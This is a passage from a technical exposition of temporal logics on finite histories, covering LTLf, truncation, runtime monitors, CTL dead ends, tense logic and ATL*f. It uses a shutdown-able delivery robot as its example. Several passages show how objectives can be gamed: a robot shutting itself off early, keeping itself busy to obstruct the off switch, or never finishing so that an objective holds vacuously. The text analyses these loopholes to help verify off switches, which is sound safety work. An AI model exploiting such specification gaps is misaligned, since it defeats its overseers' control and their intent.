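It follows that every formula holds weakly on the empty history and none holds strongly on it.

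Negation switches between the views because having no evidence against "not φ" is the same as having no proof of φ. The clause for U looks like the one in ordinary LTL, but $k$ may lie past the end of the history. For example, the formula F delivered is short for *true* U delivered. The forty-step history has positions 0 to 39, so at $k = 40$ the remaining history is empty. Since *delivered* holds weakly there, F delivered holds weakly on the whole history. Nothing holds strongly on the empty history, so F delivered holds strongly only if a delivery occurs within the forty steps.

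G not-spill is short for "not F spill". It holds weakly if F spill does not hold strongly, which is true as long as no spill has happened. It holds strongly only if F spill does not hold weakly. But F spill holds weakly on every finite history, for the same reason that F delivered does, so G not-spill never holds strongly on a finite history, even after a million steps without a spill.

U behaves like W in the weak view, and W behaves like U in the strong view. The difference between the two next operators, X and N, disappears in the same way.

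According to Eisner and Fisman in *Temporal Logic Made Practical*, the neutral view suits a test that runs until it can confirm the correct output, and the weak view suits a test that may stop at any time. They see the strong view mainly as a way to define negation under the weak view, since so few formulas hold strongly on a finite history. The strong view is also useful in bounded model checking, which searches for short runs that prove a system faulty. A run that strongly satisfies the negation of the specification is a counterexample however it continues.

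### When a verdict is final

Eisner and colleagues prove that on any non-empty history, a formula that holds strongly also holds neutrally, and one that holds neutrally also holds weakly. They call this the *strength relation theorem*. All three views agree with ordinary LTL on infinite histories, so they differ only when the history is cut short.

Their *prefix/extension theorem* is that a formula holds weakly on a history exactly when it holds weakly on every prefix of it, and strongly exactly when it holds strongly on every extension of it. So as the history grows, a formula that holds strongly continues to hold strongly, and one that fails weakly continues to fail weakly. For example, F delivered holds strongly once the robot has delivered, and G not-spill fails weakly once it has spilled. Neutral verdicts can change back and forth. In LTLf, the value of FG parked changes every time the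 robot enters or leaves its bay.

The *definitive prefix* of a history for φ is the shortest prefix on which all three views agree about φ. For F delivered, it ends at the first delivery, and for G not-spill, at the first spill. For X report, it consists of the first two states. Before that point, φ and "not φ" both hold weakly, and from then on exactly one of them holds strongly. A history in which the robot never delivers has no definitive prefix for F delivered, and no history has one for GF report or FG parked.

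### When a formula and its negation both hold

Some laws of ordinary logic fail under the weak and strong views. On the forty-step history, F delivered and its negation, G not-delivered, both hold weakly. Reading "holds weakly" as "is true" would therefore imply that the robot will eventually deliver and also that it never will. Neither formula holds strongly, so "F delivered or not F delivered" doesn't hold strongly either, even though it is always true in ordinary logic.

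Eisner and colleagues use XX$p$ on a history with one state to illustrate that "φ or not φ" need not hold strongly. They compare this to intuitionistic logic, where "φ or not φ" also need not hold. In *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2008) state that "φ or not φ" is equivalent to *true* in both views. XX$p$ is a counterexample, because *true* does hold strongly on a history with one state.

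The weak view also fails to detect contradictions inside a formula. No infinite history satisfies "FG parked and FG not-parked", since the robot cannot end up both in its bay for good and outside it for good. Every finite history is therefore a bad prefix of this formula. But each half holds weakly on every finite history, so the whole formula does too.

Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi had earlier identified *informative* prefixes, which are bad prefixes whose failure can be explained through the parts of the formula. Eisner and colleagues prove that φ fails weakly on a non-empty finite history exactly when that history is informative for φ. The weak view therefore detects failures that can be traced through the formula piece by piece, but misses those that can only be found by noticing that two pieces conflict. This limitation allows smaller automata. Eisner and Fisman report that an automaton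 that recognises every bad prefix of a safety formula of length $n$ can need a number of states doubly exponential in $n$, while a single exponential is enough for informative prefixes.

### Resets and the off switch

The same semantics solves a problem with hardware resets. A reset signal cancels everything the circuit still has to do, such as answering a request, and the accounting starts afresh when the signal goes away. Writing this into each LTL formula by hand makes the formulas long and hard to read. Eisner and colleagues add an operator for it, trunc_w, where $b$ is a condition on a single state:

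- "φ trunc_w $b$" holds on $h$ if φ holds on $h$, or if $b$ is true at some $s_k$ and φ holds weakly on $s_0 \dots s_{k-1}$.

Its dual, trunc_s, uses the strong view:

- "φ trunc_s $b$" holds on $h$ if φ holds on $h$ and, for every $s_k$ at which $b$ is true, φ holds strongly on $s_0 \dots s_{k-1}$.

In both cases, the prefix/extension theorem implies that only the first moment when $b$ is true matters. PSL and SVA, two standard hardware specification languages, include a weak reset operator.

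We can treat a shutdown as a reset by letting $b$ be *off*. Time continues after the shutdown, so $h$ is infinite, but when the operators apply the weak or strong view, they ignore what comes after the robot is first off.

| Objective φ | φ trunc_w *off* holds if | φ trunc_s *off* holds if |
|---|---|---|
| F delivered | there is a delivery, or the robot is off at some moment | there is a delivery before the robot is ever off |
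| G not-spill | there is no spill before the robot is first off | there is never a spill and the robot is never off |
| GF report | the robot reports infinitely often, or is off at some moment | the robot reports infinitely often and is never off |

With trunc_w, unfinished duties don't count as failures when the agent is shut down, but a spill that has already happened does. With trunc_s, every unfinished duty counts as a failure. The duty not to spill is never finished, so any shutdown violates it. This is a strange rule for a safety objective, because a robot that carried cups for ten years without a spill would violate G not-spill on the day its owners retire it.

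The weak operator has the opposite problem with F delivered, because a robot that switches itself off before its first step satisfies "F delivered trunc_w *off*". Similarly, "G not-spill trunc_w *off*" still holds even if the robot loses power on a ramp and the cup then slides off the tray.

A designer can apply the operator to only one part of an objective. Evaluated over the world's history, "G not-spill and (F delivered trunc_w *off*)" is not violated if a shutdown prevents the delivery, but it is violated if the cup then slides off the ramp and spills. The robot can still easily avoid having to deliver by getting itself shut down.

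An exemption written with W does not cancel duties that already exist when the shutdown comes. Suppose every request requires a report three steps later. The robot receives a request at moment 1, is off from moment 2, and never reports. The formula "(request → XXX report) W *off*" is false, because the request came before the shutdown and the report is still due at moment 4. The formula "G(request → XXX report) trunc_w *off*" is true, because the shutdown cancels the pending duty to report. Eisner and Fisman make the same comparison with a reset signal.

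Under a rival definition of the operator, the *abort* semantics, a formula holds on an interrupted history if some continuation of that history would have satisfied it. The two definitions differ on impossible duties. Suppose a badly written objective requires that after any request the robot end up permanently in its bay and also permanently outside it. The robot receives a request and is shut down one step later. This is a violation under the abort semantics, because no continuation could have fulfilled the duty, but under the truncated semantics the shutdown cancels the duty like any other.

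The abort semantics seems closer to what most people mean by "it could still have gone well", but checking formulas under it takes much more computation. Checking whether all of a system's histories satisfy a formula is PSPACE-complete under the truncated semantics, as it is for plain LTL. Under the abort semantics, the memory needed in the worst case is a tower of exponentials that gets taller with each level of nested truncate operators.

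### Verdicts while the history is still growing

A *monitor* is a program that observes a running system and reports whether a formula holds. For a monitor, the doubtful cases are the normal ones, since most of the time the system's history is still going on. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, therefore use three truth values. In their logic, LTL3, the value of φ on a finite history is

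- *true* if every infinite continuation of the history satisfies φ;
- *false* if no infinite continuation satisfies φ;
- *inconclusive* otherwise.

One example is a C++ program that must not start a thread before its initialisation has finished, written as "not-spawn U init". A monitor checking this formula reports *inconclusive* until one of the two events occurs. It then reports *false* if the thread started first or *true* if initialisation finished first, and it never changes that verdict.

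Bauer and colleagues build such a monitor from two Büchi automata, one for φ and one for "not φ". In each, they mark the states from which the automaton can still accept some infinite continuation. The monitor runs the history through both. If the automaton for φ can no longer be in a marked state, the verdict is *false*, and if the automaton for "not φ" can no longer be in one, the verdict is *true*. The monitor's size can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, but this seems rare in practice. For a well-known collection of specifications, almost all the monitors had fewer than 100 states and transitions in total.

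The prefix/extension theorem implies that φ has the LTL3 value *true* if it holds strongly and *false* if it fails weakly. The converse does not hold, because LTL3 also accounts for contradictions. For example, "FG parked and FG not-parked" is *false* in LTL3 before the robot has done anything, even though it does not fail weakly.

LTL3 allows any sequence of states as a continuation, including those in which a permanently shut-down robot starts working again. Without a model of the robot to rule these out, F delivered ("eventually delivered") remains *inconclusive* even if the robot is permanently shut down before delivery. LTL3 also doesn't treat any continuation as more likely than another. The same total ignorance comes up when a forecast ends and we have to value what follows.

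### Presumably true, presumably false

The verdict *inconclusive* covers very different situations. Under G(request → F report), a robot that has answered every request so far gets the same verdict as one that has ignored fifty. In the two-page sketch *The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?* (2007), Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart proposed splitting the inconclusive verdict in two. They worked this out in a longer report in 2008.

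The report sets four requirements for a logic of monitoring. *Impartiality* rules out the verdicts *true* and *false* while some continuation could still overturn them, and *anticipation* requires one of them as soon as no continuation could overturn it. A logic with only two values cannot be impartial. The third requirement is that φ and "not φ" get opposite and different values. The fourth is that X φ is true only if there is a next state that satisfies φ, unless φ is a tautology. LTL3 meets all of these except the third, since it can make both φ and "not φ" *inconclusive*.

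Their four-valued logic, RV-LTL, meets all four. It keeps the LTL3 verdict if that is *true* or *false*. Otherwise it puts "presumably" in front of the LTLf verdict. G(request → F report) is then *presumably true* if the robot has answered every request so far and *presumably false* if a request is unanswered.

The table applies all these readings to one truncated history of forty steps. The robot has driven out of its bay without spilling or delivering anything, and in the last step it is in a corridor sending a report.

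| Formula | Weak | Neutral (LTLf) | Strong | LTL3 | RV-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G not-spill | true | true | false | inconclusive | presumably true |
| F delivered | true | false | false | inconclusive | presumably false |
| GF report | true | true | false | inconclusive | presumably true |
| FG parked | true | false | false | inconclusive | presumably false |
| F report | true | true | true | true | true |
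| FG parked and FG not-parked | true | false | false | false | false |

In RV-LTL, as in LTLf, the verdict on GF report depends only on the last step. In *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations*, Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor criticise RV-LTL for this. They give the example of a light that alternates steadily between on and off. The formula "GF on" is *presumably true* or *presumably false* depending on when the observer stops looking, although the light behaves correctly throughout. They trace the problem to the use of LTLf, which treats a partial history as a complete one. A presumptive verdict is therefore the verdict that would hold if the system stopped at that moment. It is reasonable to want this verdict for a robot that may be switched off, even though it is an odd way to assess a light that is still flashing.

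### Objectives that no observation settles

For some objectives, an LTL3 monitor can only ever report *inconclusive*. A formula is *monitorable* after a history if some finite continuation would lead to *true* or *false*. If none would, Bauer and colleagues call the history an *ugly prefix*. Every finite history is an ugly prefix for GF report and FG parked. The same is true of G(request → F report), because a pending request can always get its report later and a future request can always go unanswered.

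People sometimes assume that only safety properties are worth monitoring. F delivered already shows that this is wrong, because a delivery settles it, and Bauer and colleagues show that some monitorable properties are neither safety properties nor negations of safety properties. One of their examples, adapted to the robot, is

$$((\textit{parked} \text{ or } \textit{driving}) \text{ U } \textit{delivered}) \text{ or } \text{G}\,\textit{parked}$$

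If the robot has so far only been parked or driving, a delivery would make the formula *true*, and a breakdown that leaves it neither parked nor driving before any delivery would make it *false*. Until either happens, RV-LTL still gives a useful verdict, which is *presumably true* if the robot has never left its bay and *presumably false* if it has been driving around without delivering. The extra values add nothing for G not-spill and F delivered, because each can get only one presumptive verdict, *presumably true* for G not-spill and *presumably false* for F delivered.

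A formula can be monitorable even if a monitor can't check all of it. "G not-spill and GF report" is monitorable because a spill can always refute it, but no finite history can confirm or refute the second half. *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* (2020) addresses the large number of non-monitorable formulas by using a "robust" version of LTL that distinguishes degrees of violation. A monitor may then reach a verdict on some degrees even if it cannot on others.

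### Defining the verdicts clause by clause

The weak and strong views are defined with a clause for each operator, but the definition of LTL3 refers to all infinite continuations at once. Bauer and colleagues claimed that this was unavoidable. Before the first observation, *report* and *not-report* are both inconclusive, but "report or not-report" is true. *Report* and *parked* are also both inconclusive, and so is "report or parked". No rule for "or" that uses only the values of its two parts can give both results.

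Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor solve this problem by giving each formula two sets of histories instead of a truth value. One set contains the histories that establish the formula, and the other contains those that refute it. "Not" swaps the two sets. For "or", they take the union of the two establishing sets and add every finite history whose infinite continuations all lie in that union. This adds the empty history to the establishing set for "report or not-report", because each of its infinite continuations establishes one half, although the empty history itself establishes neither. The empty history is not added for "report or parked", because some of its continuations start with neither report nor parked.

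They also prove that these sets correspond exactly to the sets of infinite histories that ordinary LTL assigns to the same formulas. LTL3 is therefore a more detailed way of presenting LTL, not really a different logic, and *inconclusive* is better understood as the absence of a truth value. They checked all their proofs in the proof assistant Isabelle.

The same paper justifies a practical technique called *formula progression*. Like the automata for LTLf, it tracks what the rest of the history has to satisfy, but it does so by rewriting the objective after each state. After a state with a request but no report, G(request → F report) becomes "F report and G(request → F report)". The verdict is *true* once the remaining formula holds on every history, and *false* once it holds on none. The formula can grow exponentially in bad cases, but simplifying it after each step usually keeps it manageable.

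When somebody switches robot A off, the remaining formula records what it still had to do. The weak view treats the pending parts as satisfied, and the strong view treats them as violated. If robot B takes over the round, its operators can give it the remaining formula as its objective. A's history followed by B's then satisfies the original objective exactly when B's history satisfies the remaining formula.

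## Branching time when some futures stop

The logics so far evaluate one history at a time, but some objectives are about several possible futures. "The operator can always switch the robot off" is one, because a history in which nobody touches the switch doesn't show whether the switch would have worked. Branching-time logics can express this objective by adding two path quantifiers to the temporal operators: A ("on all paths") and E ("on some path"). A path is a history that follows the model's transitions from a given state.

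Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson invented *computation tree logic* (CTL) in 1981. In CTL every temporal operator directly follows a path quantifier, so each formula is true or false at a state:

- AX φ means that φ holds at every successor of the state, and EX φ that it holds at some successor;
- AF φ means that every path from the state reaches φ, and EF φ that some path does;
- AG φ means that φ holds everywhere on every path from the state, and EG φ that it holds everywhere on some path.

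A and E combine with U in the same way. The objective about the switch is AG EF off, which means that from every state the robot can reach, some path leads to *off*. No LTL formula expresses this, and CTL in turn cannot express that FG parked holds on all paths. Emerson and Joseph Halpern's CTL* (1983) can express both, because it allows A and E in front of any combination of temporal operators.

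The usual definitions of CTL and CTL* require a *total* transition relation, meaning that every state has at least one successor. Every finite path then extends to an infinite one, so "all paths" can mean "all infinite paths". No infinite path passes through a dead end, so if a model contains dead ends, we have to decide again which paths A and E range over.

### One shutdown, four verdicts

Suppose the robot is in state $s_0$ with a parcel on its tray. One transition leads to $s_1$, where the parcel is delivered, and $s_1$ loops to itself. The other leads to $s_{off}$, where *off* is true and *delivered* is false. No transition leaves $s_{off}$. Does AF *delivered* hold at $s_0$? Does its negation, EG not-*delivered*, hold there?

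If A and E range over infinite paths only, the only path from $s_0$ is $s_0 s_1 s_1 s_1 \dots$, which contains a delivery, so AF delivered is true and EG not-delivered is false. The possibility of shutdown does not affect either result, however likely it is. At $s_{off}$, where the robot is off for good, there are no infinite paths. Every formula that starts with E is therefore false there, and every formula that starts with A is true, including both AF delivered and AG not-delivered.

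The standard CTL algorithm gives the same two verdicts at $s_0$ for a different reason. It uses the equivalence of AF φ and "φ or AX AF φ". To find the states that satisfy AF delivered, it starts with an empty set and, in each round, adds every state where *delivered* is true or whose successors are all already in the set. It stops at a *fixpoint*, a set that another round would not change. Round one adds $s_1$, where *delivered* is true, and $s_{off}$, which has no successors and therefore none outside the set. Round two adds $s_0$ because both its successors are now in the set, so AF delivered is true at $s_0$. For EG not-delivered, the algorithm starts with all states and repeatedly removes those where *delivered* is true or that have no successor left in the set. Round one removes $s_1$ and $s_{off}$, and round two removes $s_0$, so EG not-delivered is false at $s_0$.

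Over maximal paths, the finite path $s_0 s_{off}$ counts as well. It contains no delivery, so AF delivered is false and EG not-delivered is true. Adding a loop from $s_{off}$ to itself gives these verdicts too, because the robot can then follow the infinite path $s_0 s_{off} s_{off} \dots$

| Formula at $s_0$ | Infinite paths only | Fixpoint algorithm | Maximal paths | Self-loop at $s_{off}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
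| AF delivered | true | true | false | false |
| EG not-delivered | false | false | true | true |
| EF off | false | true | true | true |

The algorithm and the infinite-path reading give different results in the last row. To compute EF off, the algorithm starts with the states where *off* is true and works backwards, so it finds that $s_0$ can reach $s_{off}$. Over infinite paths EF off is false, which means that the robot can never be off, even though one of its first two transitions turns it off. This makes the infinite-path reading the worst of the four for verifying an off switch.

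The algorithm and the maximal-path reading give different results because the law behind the algorithm fails at dead ends. Over maximal paths, AF delivered is false at $s_{off}$, but AX AF delivered is true there because AX constrains only successors and $s_{off}$ has none. In this respect, AX behaves like the weak next of LTLf. Replacing AX φ in the law with "EX *true* and AX φ", which also requires a successor to exist, fixes the law. Round one then adds only $s_1$, round two adds nothing, and the algorithm evaluates AF delivered as false at $s_0$.

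### Self-loops and what they hide

A *model checker*, a program that tests whether a model satisfies a formula, can avoid the problem by making the transition relation total before evaluating any formula. *Skeleton Abstraction for Universal Temporal Properties* (2021) describes the usual method, which is to give each deadlocked state a silent action that loops back to it. A tool that skips this step and runs the fixpoint algorithm will find AF delivered true, and the result will not show that a shutdown branch was ignored. A user can use the formula AG EX *true* to check for this, since the algorithm finds it true exactly when the robot can reach no dead end. This check only works before the loops are added, because afterwards the formula is true of every model.

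Van Glabbeek, Luttik and Trčka (2009) point out in *Computation Tree Logic with Deadlock Detection* that, for CTL* formulas without X, adding self-loops always gives the same verdicts as evaluating over maximal paths. (With X, the verdicts can differ: EX *true* is false at $s_{off}$ before the loop is added and true afterward.) Like Roşu, they nevertheless object that neither method distinguishes a stopped system from one that repeats a silent step forever. This difference matters once other systems run alongside.

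Their example can be restated with two robots. Robot A is off, and robot B has exactly one step left, a delivery. In the joint model, one robot moves at a time. If A's off state is a dead end, B's delivery is the only step that can happen, so every maximal path contains it and AF delivered is true. If A's off state has a silent loop, there is also a path on which A loops forever and B never moves, so AF delivered is false. Both versions of A, taken alone, satisfy the same CTL* formulas without X, so checking A against those formulas can't show that the choice between them affects whether B's delivery is guaranteed.

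Van Glabbeek and colleagues propose a path formula, ∞, which is true of exactly the infinite paths. The formula E(not-∞ and G not-delivered) then means that the robot can stop for good without having delivered. It is true at $s_0$ in the original model and false at $s_0$ in the model with the self-loop.

The same information can go into the model instead. Van Glabbeek and colleagues add a new state where only a new proposition δ is true, with transitions to it from every dead end and from itself. This is Baier and Katoen's $s_{stop}$ with a label. Formulas then need guards, much as they did for the proposition *end* in LTLf. For example, G $p$ becomes "not-δ and G(δ or $p$)". Van Glabbeek and colleagues prove that this version and the one with ∞ can express the same properties.

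They do not make δ true at the dead end itself, although that would seem simpler, because it would reveal too much for a logic that is meant to ignore invisible steps. Suppose a dead end has the same labels as a state whose only transition leads to it. An observer sees no difference between the two states, but δ would be true only at the dead end. With the fresh state, a formula can express that the system is bound to stop, but not that it has already stopped. This restriction matters less for a robot whose designers want the moment of shutdown to be visible and have a proposition *off* to mark it. If X is available, δ needs no new symbol, since "not EX *true*" holds exactly at dead ends.

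For CTL they also suggest a lighter change. The formula E(φ U ψ) would ask only for a finite path, while EG φ would ask for an infinite one. On total models this makes no difference. On models with dead ends, it gives the verdicts of the unmodified fixpoint algorithm, because EF spreads backwards along finite paths and a state survives the computation of EG only if it always has a surviving successor. So the algorithm's verdict on AF delivered is not nonsense. It means that the robot delivers unless it stops first, which resembles the weak truncation operator for resets. The stricter maximal-path verdict is still available in this version of CTL, through the formula

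$$\text{E}(\text{not-}\textit{delivered}\ \text{U}\ \text{AG}\,\text{not-}\textit{delivered})$$

This is true when the robot can reach, without having delivered, a state from which it can never deliver. It is true at $s_0$, because $s_{off}$ is such a state.

### Finite paths and final states

Another option is to let A and E range over finite paths only. In 1985 Moshe Vardi and Larry Stockmeyer gave CTL* a semantics that uses all finite paths from a state, including the path that consists of the state alone. Belardinelli, Lomuscio and colleagues show in *Alternating-time Temporal Logic on Finite Traces* that this makes AF φ equivalent to φ. If every finite path from $s_0$ must contain a delivery, the one-state path must contain it, so the delivery must be happening now. EG φ is also equivalent to φ, because the one-state path satisfies it whenever φ holds now. Because this semantics treats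 every truncated history as a complete one, the robot would violate AF delivered at $s_0$ even if it had no off switch and were one step from the recipient.

Belardinelli and colleagues avoid the collapse by marking some states of the model as *final* and letting A and E range only over finite paths that end in a final state. Every state in their models has a successor, so in the example $s_{off}$ gets a loop. If $s_1$ and $s_{off}$ are both final, AF delivered is false at $s_0$, because the path $s_0 s_{off}$ ends in a final state without a delivery. If only $s_1$ is final, AF delivered is true. A again leaves out the shutdown branch, this time because the modeller didn't mark $s_{off}$ as final. The choice of final states is therefore part of the objective, although it looks like part of the description of the building.

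### Runs that stop because nobody acts

Each of these readings selects certain paths as whole runs. In *Reactive Temporal Logic*, van Glabbeek (2020) specifies this selection separately, as a *completeness criterion* written next to the formula. Under the default criterion, a path is complete if it is infinite or ends in a state with no successors. This amounts to the progress assumption that verification usually makes. Dropping that assumption gives the trivial criterion, under which every path is complete.

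The default criterion fails when a system needs cooperation from its surroundings. Van Glabbeek's example is a vending machine that accepts a coin, produces a pretzel, and starts again. Its only maximal path is infinite, so the formula for "a pretzel follows every coin" holds, as it should. But the formula for "a coin follows every pretzel" also holds, even though customers may stop buying.

He therefore adds a set $B$ of *blockable* actions, those the environment may refuse to take part in. A path is now complete if it is infinite or ends in a state where every outgoing transition has a label in $B$. With $B = \{\textit{coin}\}$, the machine may wait forever for a coin but may not keep one without producing a pretzel. The first formula is still true and the second is false. *Progress, Justness and Fairness in Modal μ-Calculus Formulae* (2024) adapts this version of progress to a different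 temporal logic.

Blockable actions suit a shutdown that somebody can undo. Suppose the robot's off state has one outgoing transition, *switch-on*, which needs the operator. If nothing is blockable, no path may stop in the off state, so the formula AG(off → AF not-off) is true, meaning that whenever the robot is off, it is eventually switched on again. With *switch-on* in $B$, the robot may stay off forever and the formula is false. The off state is neither a dead end nor absorbing, because the robot can leave it. A history that stops there is complete if *switch-on* is blockable, although it would be truncated in the default sense. A finite history can therefore be a whole run either because nothing can follow it or because what could follow it depends on somebody who never acts.

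Putting *switch-off* in $B$ allows the operator never to press the switch. Paths on which the operator does press it remain complete, so they still count in the evaluation and still refute AF delivered.

### Who may be kept waiting

A completeness criterion can also exclude infinite paths. Solving the problem with robots A and B requires this, since the unwanted path is the one on which A loops silently forever. Van Glabbeek uses two bars to illustrate the same problem. Bart is in London and wants one beer, while Alice and Cameron drink without pause in Tokyo. If one model covers both bars, it has an infinite path on which only Alice and Cameron are ever served. Progress doesn't exclude this path, because something always happens on it.

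*Justness* does exclude it. A path is just if, whenever a transition is possible, the path later contains that transition or another that uses one of the same resources. Serving Alice in Tokyo uses nothing that Bart's beer needs, so Bart gets his beer on every just path. Likewise, A's silent loop uses nothing that B needs, so assuming justness restores B's guaranteed delivery. If all three drinkers share one barman, justness no longer guarantees Bart a beer, because serving the others uses the barman too. The guarantee then requires weak fairness, which is a stronger assumption.

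For an off switch, AG EF *off* only requires that a path to *off* exists from every state, so a robot could satisfy it while always choosing another path. A stronger requirement could follow one that van Glabbeek sets for schedulers, which must always remain able to accept a client's request, even if the client never makes one. He expresses this by evaluating "infinitely many requests" with the request removed from the blockable actions, which amounts to assuming that the client does want to make requests and checking that they succeed.

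For the robot, the requirement is that every complete path contains *switch-off* when that action is not blockable. Under justness, the requirement fails if the robot can keep itself busy with whatever component the switch needs, and a designer would want to detect that kind of obstruction. Under weak fairness, we assume that if pressing the switch stays possible forever, the press eventually happens, whatever the robot prefers to do, so the requirement could hold even for this robot. Van Glabbeek makes this criticism of a scheduler that passes only under weak fairness, since nothing in its design prevents it from ignoring a client forever. A fairness assumption is harmless when it describes the environment, but here we would be assuming the property we want to test.

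The freedom to halt while not using a shared resource goes back to Dijkstra's 1965 requirement for computers that take turns in a *critical section*, a part of a program that only one of them may execute at a time. Van Glabbeek captures this freedom by making the step out of the noncritical section blockable. He keeps the step out of the critical section unblockable because a solution must assume that no computer stays there forever. If robots share a lift, a design can therefore tolerate a shutdown in the corridor, but its guarantee to the other robots no longer holds if one is switched off inside the lift.

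### The end of time in Prior's tense logic

Philosophers had a version of the dead-end problem before logics for programs existed. According to Øhrstrøm's *Highlights in the Development of Tense-Logic* (2023), Arthur Prior, a logician from New Zealand, first presented his *tense logic* on 27 August 1954. In this logic, F $p$ means that $p$ is true at some later moment, and G $p$ means that $p$ is true at every later moment. Unlike F and G in LTL, these operators exclude the present.

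A natural axiom for such a logic is

$$\text{G}\,p \rightarrow \text{F}\,p$$

or "what will always be will at some time be". Suppose that every moment has a later one. If G $p$ is true, then $p$ is true at that later moment, so F $p$ is true. At a last moment, though, G $p$ is true for every $p$, because there is no later moment to refute it, and F $p$ is false for every $p$, because there is none to confirm it. The axiom therefore holds on exactly those time orders that have no last moment, which is the condition that a total transition relation imposes on models of programs. Even G *false* is true at a last moment, and it is true nowhere else, so it marks the end of time as *last* does in LTLf.

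The corresponding law for LTL's operators also holds on finite histories, because LTL's "always" and "eventually" include the present. If $p$ is always true, it is true now, and so it is eventually true. LTLf users therefore don't notice the failure until they write a formula containing "next". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* lists whether time has an end among the questions that formal models of time have to answer. In tense logic, one way to answer it is to accept or drop the axiom.

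Prior later worked with branching time, an idea that the young Saul Kripke had suggested to him in correspondence, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arthur Prior*. In these models the moments form a tree, in which each moment has one past but can have many futures. A history is a *maximal chain*, a set of moments that are all ordered in time and to which no other moment can be added without breaking this order. This definition allows a history to end. If we unroll the robot's model into a tree, the loop at $s_1$ becomes an endless line of moments, while $s_0$ and $s_{off}$ form a maximal chain with a last moment. Maximal chains from $s_0$ thus correspond to maximal paths.

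Prior developed two accounts of what "will" means in such a tree, which he associated with Charles Sanders Peirce and William of Ockham. On the *Peircean* reading, "the parcel will be delivered" is true at a moment if every history through that moment contains a later delivery. This is false at $s_0$ because the history that ends at $s_{off}$ contains no delivery. "The parcel will never be delivered" is also false there, because the other history does contain one. On the *Ockhamist* reading, a sentence about the future is true or false only relative to the history we suppose to be actual. The parcel will be delivered relative to the endless history, but not relative to the short one.

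CTL's AF is close to the Peircean "will", except that AF includes the present, and the formulas that CTL* evaluates on single paths are close to the Ockhamist "will". Someone certifying the robot before its round wants to know what is guaranteed, which is what the Peircean reading assesses. On that reading, "it will deliver" is false if a shutdown before delivery is possible, even if none occurs. Someone reviewing yesterday's round wants the Ockhamist reading, which assesses what actually happened.

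Prior's axiom fails at $s_{off}$ on both readings, because G $p$ is true and F $p$ is false on the only history there. Allowing only endless histories would not help, because no history would then pass through $s_{off}$. F $p$ would be vacuously true for every $p$ on the Peircean reading, even though the robot is off for good, and the Ockhamist reading would have no history on which to evaluate the sentence.

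### What agents can bring about before the end

The quantifiers A and E do not distinguish between the robot's choices and the operator's. *Alternating-time temporal logic* (ATL*) replaces them with ⟨⟨C⟩⟩, where C is a group of agents. The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ψ means that the agents in C have strategies that guarantee ψ, whatever everyone else does. The quantifier A is the special case in which C is empty.

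Belardinelli and colleagues define a finite version, ATL*f, with the same final states as before. At each step all agents choose an action, and the combination of actions determines the next state. ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ψ is true if the agents in C have a joint strategy such that ψ holds on every finite path that follows the strategy and ends in a final state. If a play passes through several final states, ψ must hold on the path up to each one. In their chess example, the final states are those in which a king is in check. As in LTLf, GF queen is true on a finite path if the black queen is on the board at the last moment. Since each path ends in a check, ⟨⟨Black⟩⟩ GF queen means that Black can ensure that the black queen is on the board whenever there is a check.

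Suppose that at $s_0$ the robot can deliver or wait, and the operator can press the switch or leave it alone. Pressing leads to $s_{off}$ whatever the robot does. If $s_1$ and $s_{off}$ are both final, ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩ F delivered is false, because the operator can press at once. The formula ⟨⟨robot, operator⟩⟩ F delivered is true, because together they can leave the switch alone and deliver. The branching formula AF delivered is also false at $s_0$, but that doesn't show that delivery depends on the operator's cooperation.

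If only $s_1$ is final, ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩ F delivered becomes true even for a robot that always waits, because none of its plays reaches a final state and so there is no finished path on which the objective could fail. The same strategy even makes ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩ *false* true. On infinite histories ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ *false* can never be true, but in ATL*f, as Belardinelli and colleagues note, it means that C has a strategy with no finished outcomes. A robot can therefore satisfy an ATL*f objective vacuously by never finishing, whereas it can satisfy an LTLf objective vacuously by stopping early.

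This exception also affects their claim that if all agents together can guarantee ψ, then some finished path satisfies ψ. If the robot always waits and the operator never presses, no path finishes, so the two agents guarantee *false* even though no path satisfies it. The claim holds only if the agents' strategy leads to at least one finished path.

The algorithm for checking these formulas translates ψ into a deterministic finite automaton and runs it alongside the model. It then looks for a strategy that keeps the play in *safe* combinations of model state and automaton state. A combination is unsafe only if the model is in a final state and the automaton is not in an accepting one. This shows the loophole, since the group C wins either by satisfying ψ at every final state it reaches or by avoiding final states. Checking can take doubly exponential time for ATL*f, as it can for ATL*, but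 it needs only automata that read finite words. It takes polynomial time for the fragments that pair each quantifier with one temporal operator, as CTL does.

A designer can test for the loophole by checking that ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩ *false* is false, which means that every strategy of the robot has some finished outcome. This holds if the operator can always switch the robot off and the designer makes *off* a final state. If the robot always waits, there is then a finished path on which it is off and the parcel is still on its tray, so waiting no longer guarantees F delivered.

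## Who decides when the history ends

An LTLf formula is either true or false of a finite history, but LTLf doesn't specify who decides when the history ends. That affects what an agent must do to meet an LTLf objective. If the agent can choose when to stop, it needs only one prefix of its run to satisfy the formula, and can stop there. If an overseer can stop it at any moment, every prefix must satisfy the formula, because any of them could be the whole history.

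Both conditions appear in work on *synthesis*, the automatic construction of strategies from formulas. In *Symbolic LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis* (2023), an agent enforces a formula if some finite prefix of the run satisfies it whatever the environment does, and the environment enforces a formula if every finite prefix satisfies it whatever the agent does. According to Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues in *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (2018), the conditions differ because the agent controls stopping. The agent can stop when its formula is satisfied, but the environment's formula must hold whenever the agent stops. *LTLf Synthesis Under Environment Specifications for Reachability and Safety Properties* (2023) allows either condition for the agent's task and either for the environment. Applying the second condition to a robot with an off switch, so that the robot's formula must hold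 whenever the overseer stops the run, is an interpretation of these definitions.

### Three objectives under two kinds of control

Suppose the robot starts with a parcel on its tray, some distance from the recipient. If the robot chooses when the history ends, it can guarantee F delivered whenever it can guarantee a delivery, because it can deliver and then stop. It cannot guarantee F delivered if an overseer chooses the end, because the overseer can stop it after the first moment, before it reaches the recipient. Requiring every prefix to satisfy the formula therefore reduces to requiring delivery at the first moment. The same collapse occurs when CTL's quantifiers range over all finite paths.

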